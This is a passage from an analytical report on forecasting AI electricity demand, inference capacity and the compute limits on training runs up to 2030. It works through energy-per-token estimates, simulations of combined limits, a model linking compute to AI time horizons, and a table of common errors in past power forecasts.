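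A million copies each generating 500 words, or about 670 tokens, a second would generate about 670 million tokens a second in total. Six percent of the 12 gigawatts assumed earlier for OpenAI in 2027 is 720 megawatts, which allows about 1.1 joules per token.

| Energy per token | Power for a million copies | Share of 12 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 J | 0.3 GW | 3% |
| 1.5 J | 1.0 GW | 9% |
| 2.8 J | 1.9 GW | 16% |
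| 18 J | 12 GW | all of it |

The forecast passes this check if the copies work with short inputs or cache nearly everything. Newer chips would help, and AI 2027 also relies on large gains in algorithmic efficiency. But a model much larger than Kimi K2.6 could use up the margin.

Speed is a harder problem than power. With a delay of 5 milliseconds per step and speculative decoding that yields about three tokens per step, a Blackwell rack can't give any user more than about 600 tokens a second, even with a tiny batch. Reaching the forecast's 670 would require a faster kind of inference chip or a much shorter delay. Running 50 million copies at human speed instead would produce the same number of words and could use far larger batches, although faster copies would finish urgent tasks sooner.

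*Counting AGIs* quotes a less specific claim by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that the resources used to train a model could run millions of instances of it by about 2027, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. At ten times human speed, or about 130 tokens a second, the 5-gigawatt cluster that Anthropic predicted for 2027 could run 2 million agents at 18 joules per token, or 25 million at 1.5 joules. At a hundred times human speed, it could run 200,000 to 2.5 million, so his claim holds at that speed only in the most favourable cases.

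These calculations treat an agent as a stream of tokens, which may not be able to replace an employee. When Epoch AI presented its estimate, it remarked that the buildout could support more agents than the United States has workers. However, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that when the organization tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work in November 2026, none met its standard for an employee. Power limits how many agents can run at once, but their usefulness depends on how often they finish a job without help.

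### Dividing power between training and inference

OpenAI divided its computation about equally between inference and research and development in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. In 2024, research and development had the larger share.

Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* explains that experiments take up much of the research half. A chart in Ostrovsky's overview shows that final training runs took less than a quarter of research spending on computation at OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. If OpenAI's ratio held in 2025, final runs accounted for at most about an eighth of its total spending on computation.

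A forecaster shouldn't apply one company's split to all AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computation in 2025. The rest went to companies with other needs, such as ranking posts and advertisements or renting chips to customers.

The share of power used for inference could rise or fall by 2030. Growing revenue from users gives developers a reason to devote more power to serving them. AI 2027 forecasts a shift away from serving users at the leading company, because AI systems would do the research themselves. In its projection, running those systems takes 5% to 10% of computation, experiments 35% and generating training data 20%. Generating data is physically the same work as inference, so an outsider who measured only the power draw might not be able to distinguish the two.

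An inference share of one-third to two-thirds seems reasonable for 2030. For a given total, the high end supports twice as many agents as the low end. The choice of model, speed and input length had a much larger effect, changing the campus's total by a factor of 35.

### Why cheaper requests can raise total energy use

When a request takes less energy, total energy use still rises if people make enough additional requests. Economists call this a rebound. Suppose the price of a request falls in proportion to its energy, and the number of requests scales as price^(−ε), where ε is the elasticity of demand. Total energy use then scales as price^(1−ε). If the price halves and ε is 1.5, people make 2.8 times as many requests and total energy use rises by 41%. If ε is 0.5, they make 1.4 times as many and total energy use falls by 29%.

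Mytton expects total usage to grow if demand is elastic (ε above 1). The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI, while AI's total power has roughly doubled each year. This is consistent with a strong rebound but doesn't prove one, because models also gained abilities that people would have paid for at the old price. What counts as a request also changes when users switch from chat to agents.

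Forecasts of token use can be hard to reconcile with forecasts of power. Business Today's *AI agents are coming for every day tasks* reports that Goldman Sachs expects use to grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, to 120 quadrillion tokens a month, as cheaper processing makes complex applications affordable. That is about 46 billion tokens a second, most of them input. At the energy per token calculated for Kimi K2.6, fully busy Blackwell racks could process them with about 2 to 7 gigawatts. Other factors, such as larger models, research, or spare capacity for busy hours, would have to account for the rest of the 100 gigawatts that American AI may have by 2030.

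The Goldman Sachs figure may also be far too low. Epoch AI cites an estimate from the newsletter Exponential View that providers already process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, and that this number grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, token use would reach Goldman Sachs' 2030 total within about a year.

Supply is growing more slowly than demand. For a fixed model and input length, Epoch AI expects the world's inference capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year. It estimates demand at current prices to be between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second, and supply to be 6 billion for requests with 25,000 input tokens. If both trends continue, demand will overtake supply between five months and three years after the starting date.

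In such a shortage, a more efficient model wouldn't immediately change energy use, because operators would use the freed capacity to serve waiting requests. Power use would rise later if the extra revenue paid for more data centres. Epoch AI expects prices for the best models to rise in the meantime, and everyday users to move to smaller models that use less energy per answer.

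## Checking a forecast against other limits and past errors

By the campus formula, a 10-gigawatt site could put about 2.8e29 FLOP into one model in 2030. Its owner would also need chips to fill the site, enough data to train on, and several hundred billion dollars. The smallest of these limits sets the size of the run:

C_max = min(C_power, C_chips, C_data, C_latency, C_finance)

To compare the limits, a forecaster converts each one to the training FLOP it allows. A longer training run raises the power, chip and latency limits. If the chips allow 1e29 FLOP and the power allows 3e29, another power plant would not allow any more training compute.

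In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated four of these limits for 2030. The last column gives the midpoint of each range on a log scale.

| Limit | 80% range (FLOP) | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2e28 to 2e30 | 2e29 |
| Chips | 1e29 to 5e30 | 7e29 |
| Data | 6e28 to 2e32 | 3.5e30 |
| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 | 1.7e31 |

### Where the other ranges come from

Epoch AI projected that chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year. The scarce steps were advanced packaging, which joins processor dies to their memory, and the production of high-bandwidth memory. Silicon wafers were plentiful by comparison, since the 2 million H100s expected in 2024 needed only about 5% of the 5-nanometre capacity at TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. In the middle case, one developer could train on the equivalent of 100 million H100s in 2030, enough for 9e29 FLOP.

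The data limit is calculated from two rules of thumb. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and a model makes the best use of its computation with about 20 tokens per parameter. With D tokens, the largest efficient run is therefore 6 × D × D / 20, or 0.3 × D² FLOP. Epoch AI put the text on the indexed web at about 500 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5e28 FLOP. Images and video might add 400 trillion more tokens. Epoch AI's range for usable tokens, 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion, spans a factor of about 50, and because the formula squares D, the resulting training runs span a factor of more than 2,500.

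Latency matters because some of the work has to happen in sequence. A model passes each batch of data through its layers one after another, forwards and then backwards, and has to finish one batch before it starts the next. Adding chips doesn't shorten the delays between these steps. The minimum training time is

T = delay per layer × number of layers × number of batches

Epoch AI's example model has 700 trillion parameters and about 900 layers, and trains on batches of 60 million tokens. At 120 microseconds per layer, each batch takes 0.11 seconds. The model needs about 230 million batches, so training takes about 290 days, close to the nine-month maximum that Epoch AI assumed. The run would use 6e31 FLOP. Allowing for slower links between servers reduces the total to 7e30 FLOP, which is still far more than the power would allow.

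### What has changed by late 2026

If the 30 gigawatts of AI chips sold by the end of 2025 did as much computation per watt as H100s, they would equal about 17 million H100s. Epoch AI put the total at 1.5 to 3.5 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2024, so supply grew by a factor of 2.2 to 3.4 a year. Epoch AI's assumptions about production and chip speed imply a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 a year.

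The same two steps, packaging and memory, are still limiting production. The Standard's *AI boom turns chip packaging into the next battleground for semiconductors* reports that demand exceeds packaging capacity, and that Nvidia is providing billions of dollars to expand a supplier other than TSMC. Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* reports that SK Hynix, a Korean memory maker, expects demand for memory to exceed supply until 2030. The company has committed more than half of its planned output for 2027 and 2028, and one new $13 billion plant won't start until 2030. But these shortages can end abruptly, and Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, raises the risk of overcapacity later.

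In 2024, Epoch AI expected power to run short before chips. For 2027, chips may well run short first, because analysts were already blaming a shortage of dies for limiting shipments in late 2025. There are also new difficulties with power. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports that American voters rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026. It also quotes an executive at the insurance firm Marsh who expects 50% to 60% of projects to miss the one-to-two-year timeline that developers are counting on.

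The data limit looks less firm than it did, because developers now train models partly on text and solutions that other models generate. Epoch AI calculated that generating a full training set this way might take about as much computation as the training itself. A developer that runs out of human data could then continue by using twice the computation, which would require more chips and power. Epoch AI called this speculative. Models trained on poor generated data can get worse, and checking quality is much easier in mathematics and programming than elsewhere.

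Latency is a more distant limit than before. Epoch AI's calculation assumed servers with fast links between eight GPUs, whereas the GB200 racks described earlier link 72. Larger batches would also push this limit back, if the batches of 1.1 billion tokens in Epoch AI's 2025 design prove workable.

Money is the hardest limit to convert, because it depends on what investors believe. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the hardware for a three-month run of 2e29 FLOP would cost about $200 billion, or half that if the run lasted six months. At the 2026 price of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the 10-gigawatt campus would cost about $320 billion. That is about a third of the industry's yearly capital spending on AI, which Epoch AI says is approaching $1 trillion. An August 2026 case study of Anthropic, listed in Epoch AI's overview of AI finances, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the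 immediate obstacle to growth at the frontier.

Finance could become an obstacle later. The leading developers have been growing faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips, and that can't continue indefinitely. A company with 6% of the world's AI capacity that doubled its share every year would own all of it in about four years. After that, it could grow only as fast as total production. Epoch AI thinks a faster buildout, starting from nearly $1 trillion a year, would require dramatic economic changes.

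### Why the combined limit is lower than it looks

The lowest midpoint in the first table, 2e29 FLOP, is too high to use as the best estimate of the largest run, because any one of the limits could turn out lower than expected.

Suppose that power and chips are each equally likely to allow a training run of 1e29, 2e29 or 4e29 FLOP, independently of each other. Each limit has a median of 2e29, but the run can be no larger than the smaller of the two. The smaller limit is 1e29 in five of the nine equally likely combinations, 2e29 in three and 4e29 in one, so its median is 1e29 and its average is about 1.7e29. The median falls because a run can be large only if both limits are high.

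A simulation using Epoch AI's ranges draws a value for each of the four limits from a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a log scale) with 80% of its values inside the published range. It keeps the smallest of the four values and repeats the process many times.

| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Lowest of the four midpoints | 2e29 FLOP |
| Median of the smallest value | 1e29 FLOP |
| Middle 80% of the smallest values | 1e28 to 6e29 FLOP |
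| Share of draws below 2e29 | 67% |
| Limit that was smallest | Power 59%, chips 24%, data 17% |
| Median if power allowed ten times as much | 2.7e29 FLOP |

Ten times as much power makes the median training run only 2.6 times as large, because chips or data then become the limit in most draws. A forecaster who considers power alone would expect it to be ten times as large.

The simulation treats the limits as independent, which is too pessimistic, because an industry that spends heavily on chips will probably also spend heavily on power. Epoch AI's model accounts for this with a correlation of 0.5 between growth in power and growth in chip production. If all the limits were perfectly correlated, the median would return to 2e29, so the median should lie between 1e29 and 2e29. Epoch AI's published result for all four limits is 2e29, at the top of that range. Its distributions are not symmetrical,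 so the midpoints used here only approximate its medians.

### From computation to capability

Most forecasters care about a limit on computation for what it implies about AI's abilities. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models that link. It measures ability by the time horizon, which the research organisation METR defines as how long a skilled person would need to do software tasks that an AI system completes half of the time. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

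Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on training computation C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A:

Y = F(A × C)

The second describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the computation that developers spend on experiments, λ is the return on those experiments, and β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find. When E grows at a steady rate, A settles into growing at λ/β times that rate. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, the growth rates combine into

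growth in Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in computation

where γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training computation. Both the time horizon and OpenAI's research computation grew at steady rates over the period, which implies that γ is constant. In that case, halving the growth rate of computation also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, and the doubling time goes from 7 months to 14.

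Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family has several sizes trained with nearly the same methods, so differences within a family come mostly from computation. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. After they allowed for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% when they corrected for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. The line flattens somewhat for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive.

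The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its spending on computation, which grows at the past rate until about 2028 and then slows. On that projection, AI systems would reach a time horizon of one month in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. If the systems have to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. It is longer because the stricter milestone comes later on either path, so more of the remaining progress falls after the slowdown.

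The result depends on the assumption that experiments, not researchers, determine how fast algorithms improve. That assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster without more hardware. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research labour to the second equation. A slowdown in computation then matters less if the supply of labour, which could include AI systems, keeps growing.

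The example growth rates from the start of the report show how much the effect of a power limit depends on this assumption about research. Suppose power doubles and chips become 40% more efficient each year, so computation grows 2.8-fold a year. If power then stops growing, computation grows by only 40% a year. In the model, the time horizon's growth rate falls by two-thirds, and its doubling time rises from 7 months to 21. But if algorithms went on improving 3.5-fold a year, the rate that Whitfill and colleagues estimate, the growth rate would fall by only 30% and the doubling time would rise to 10 months.

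Later estimates have weakened the paper's starting point. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) put a stricter version at about four months. If computation has not sped up by as much, something else, such as better training methods, has contributed. The paper is still useful for comparing a slowdown with no slowdown, but its dates are probably too late.

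### Old forecasts that were too high

People have been predicting for decades that computers would strain the electricity supply. In a 1999 Forbes article, *Dig More Coal: The PCs Are Coming*, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity. They thought it reasonable to project that half of the grid would power the digital economy within a decade.

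Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the starting estimate was about eight times too high. Huber and Mills had allowed 1,000 watts for a typical computer and its accessories, several times what such machines drew. Extending the trend then made the error larger. Arshad reports that data centres used only 1.9% of American electricity in 2018. Computers and networks elsewhere add to that, but the total was far below half.

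In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Lovins (2025) attributes the claim to the coal industry, with a date of 2020, and says that senior officials believed it and that investors lost money on hundreds of unneeded power plants. The gas-plant boom that showed how fast American companies can build therefore also left them with too many plants.

Andrae and Edler (2015), in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*, made a more careful forecast of worldwide electricity use by devices, networks, data centres and manufacturing. In the middle case, these would use about 21% of the world's electricity in 2030, and in the worst case 51%. Data centres alone would use about 3,000 terawatt-hours in the middle case, roughly three times what the IEA now projects for that year, even with AI included.

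This time the main error was in the efficiency assumption. Andrae and Edler tied electricity use to fast-growing data traffic, then subtracted an assumed yearly improvement in the energy needed per unit of traffic. The actual improvement was much larger, and even a small error in a yearly rate compounds over 15 years.

Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020) measured that improvement in *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates* by counting servers, drives and network equipment and multiplying each by its energy use, instead of extrapolating from data traffic. Between 2010 and 2018, the annual energy use of the world's data centres rose 6%, from 194 to 205 terawatt-hours, while the amount of computing they did rose about 6.5-fold. Energy per unit of computing therefore fell by 20% a year. Servers had become more efficient, operators were running several jobs on one machine instead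 of leaving it mostly idle, and much of the work had moved from small server rooms to large sites with better cooling.

Anyone who extended that flat line would also have been wrong. The IEA's figure for 2025 is 485 terawatt-hours, more than twice the total for 2018. The two counts use different methods, but that doesn't explain such a large gap. AI added a new source of demand, and some of the earlier savings could happen only once. Lovins reports that cooling overhead averaged 150 units per 100 units of server energy in 2007 and 56 in 2024, with some sites at 10 to 15. A site at 10 has little left to save on cooling.

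### A forecast that was too low

Epoch AI's central estimate in 2024 was too low. It projected that American AI data centres would have 30 gigawatts of power by 2030, but the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 already needed about that much.

Epoch AI's forecast started from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and implied growth of 47% a year, which gives 6.5 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about 9 after a generous allowance for cooling. If the United States had half to three-quarters of the chips by then, it had 15 to 22 gigawatts' worth. Some of those chips may not have been running yet, but the forecast was probably too low by a factor of about two after only two years.

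Part of the error came from calculating AI's capacity as the difference between two large numbers. Epoch AI also based its forecast of growth in total American data centre capacity on utilities' plans, which reflected what customers had requested so far. AI companies then requested much more and began building their own power plants. Epoch AI called its assumptions conservative and warned that AI could take capacity from other uses, but it presented 30 gigawatts as its central figure.

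The error had less effect on the forecast of the largest training run, because Epoch AI's 26% share for a single run was probably too high, which partly offset the error.

### Whether today's forecasts repeat the old mistake

Lovins, an energy analyst who has long argued for efficiency, thinks the industry is overestimating demand again. He argues that demand for AI services is unproven, that the energy needed per unit of service falls by about 75% a year, and that forecasters are extending local booms to the whole country. American electricity use rose by only 2% in 2024, and data centres' share rose from 4.4% to 4.5%. By February 2025, large new users in Texas had requested 99 gigawatts, more than the state's record peak demand of 85.5. Estimates for the world's data centres in 2030 differed by a factor of seven.

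Part of Lovins's argument has held up well. Requests greatly exceed what developers will build, as Uptime Institute's much lower estimates also suggest. Lovins is also right that a power plant that takes 20 to 30 years to pay for itself is a risky way to serve a technology that changes every year. Even if demand in 2030 matches the highest forecasts, the plant's owner will still need customers in 2045.

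Lovins's case against high demand in this decade is weaker. He puts AI at 11% of the electricity used by data centres in 2025, or an average of 6 gigawatts. The AI chips in existence that year would have drawn about 22 gigawatts on average at full load, assuming that the total doubled during the year. They would have drawn 6 to 14 gigawatts at the 30% to 63% of capacity calculated earlier for inference and training. His figure is at the bottom of this range, so he may have started from too low a level, the reverse of Huber and Mills's mistake.

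Lovins also counts some efficiency gains twice. He says Nvidia's chips needed 150 joules per inference in 2020 and 24 in 2024, an improvement of about sixfold. He then multiplies that by five because the newer chips are faster, for a total of 31. But if 24 joules is the energy for one inference, it already reflects the chip's speed. He also cites an estimate that multiplies a 25-fold reduction in energy by a 30-fold gain in performance to get 750, which has the same problem if the two gains overlap.

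Forecasters have been raising their estimates. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, expects American data centres to need 106 gigawatts by 2035, up 36% from its forecast seven months earlier, according to ITPro's *US data center power demand forecast to hit 106GW by 2035*. A higher forecast is weak evidence by itself, since the same boom can influence all forecasters. Chip sales and satellite images of finished buildings are much better evidence, and nobody had anything like them in 1999. They make a large error about present demand less likely, but they are of little help in predicting demand in the 2030s.

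### Errors to look for

In November 2026, the insurance broker Howden reported that the power going to American data centres had grown by an average of 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity had grown by 2%. Arshad correctly reported this as demand growing about ten times faster than the grid, but TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reported that demand "currently outstrips supply by ten times".

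Figures in the same article refute this. Data centres took 0.1% of grid capacity in 2000 and 5% in 2025, so the grid's capacity in 2025 was 20 times their demand. The growth rates are consistent with those shares. If demand grows 19% a year and grid capacity grows 2%, demand's share of capacity rises 47-fold in 25 years, from 0.1% to 4.7%.

At these rates, data centres were adding fewer gigawatts than the grid was. They had a 5% share of the grid's capacity, so growing by 19% added about 1% of that capacity, while the grid itself grew by 2%. If both rates stayed constant, data centres would start adding more each year than the grid does in about 2030. There could still be a shortage before then, because other customers need some of the new capacity and not all of it is firm.

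Howden also calculated that data centres would have to get up to 58% of their power off the grid, or about 110 gigawatts, to keep their share of the grid at 5% until 2030. Howden considers that much off-grid power unlikely. With the 1,318 gigawatts of American capacity that CSIS reports, keeping the share at 5% would mean supplying nearly 90% of new data-centre demand off the grid. S&P Global, a market-research company, projects about a quarter. No rule requires the share to stay at 5%, so it is more likely to rise.

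The tightest limit depends on how much of each resource is available relative to demand, as well as on how fast the resource grows. A Stanford course page lists yearly growth of 15% for energy capacity, 28% for memory bandwidth, 35% for networks and 45% for chip production. It names energy as the current bottleneck because it grows most slowly, though a slow-growing resource may still be plentiful. The page also subtracts 15% from the 310% growth in demand to get a gap of 295% a year, which leaves out gains in efficiency. If chips do 40% more computation per joule each year, 15% more energy supports 61% more computation.

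Requests for power are another unreliable measure. In Britain, applications for grid connections rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts in less than a year, largely because of data centres, according to TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox*. Developers have good reason to apply early and for more than they need, since they might lose their place in the queue if they wait. The British regulator has proposed requiring fees and proof of financing, which should make the queue a better guide to demand.

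The table lists these errors with others from earlier in the report.

| Error | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Reading growth rates as levels | "Ten times" with no gigawatts attached | Find both amounts and divide them |
| Taking the slowest-growing input as the limit | A ranking by percentage per year | Convert each input to FLOP for the same date |
| Counting requests as demand | A total larger than a region's peak demand | Count sites under construction and discount the rest |
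| Extending a local boom | National growth inferred from Virginia or Texas | Compare with national electricity use |
| Starting from the wrong level | Device power taken from a rating or a guess | Look for measurements, or count chips sold |
| Assuming the wrong efficiency trend | Energy that rises in step with traffic or tokens | Separate lasting gains from one-time savings |
| Counting a gain twice | Energy savings multiplied by speed | Ask whether energy per task already includes speed |
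| Subtracting two large numbers | AI capacity calculated as what is left over | Estimate AI directly, from chips or sites |
| Confusing capacity with average draw | Gigawatts converted to terawatt-hours at full load | Apply a measured load for training or inference |
| Reading a condition as a prediction | "Would have to" becomes "will" | Find the condition and ask whether anything enforces it |
| Using the lowest median as the combined limit | One central figure and no ranges | Simulate the limits together |
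| Turning a power limit into a capability limit | No stated rate of progress in algorithms | Repeat the forecast with faster and slower progress |
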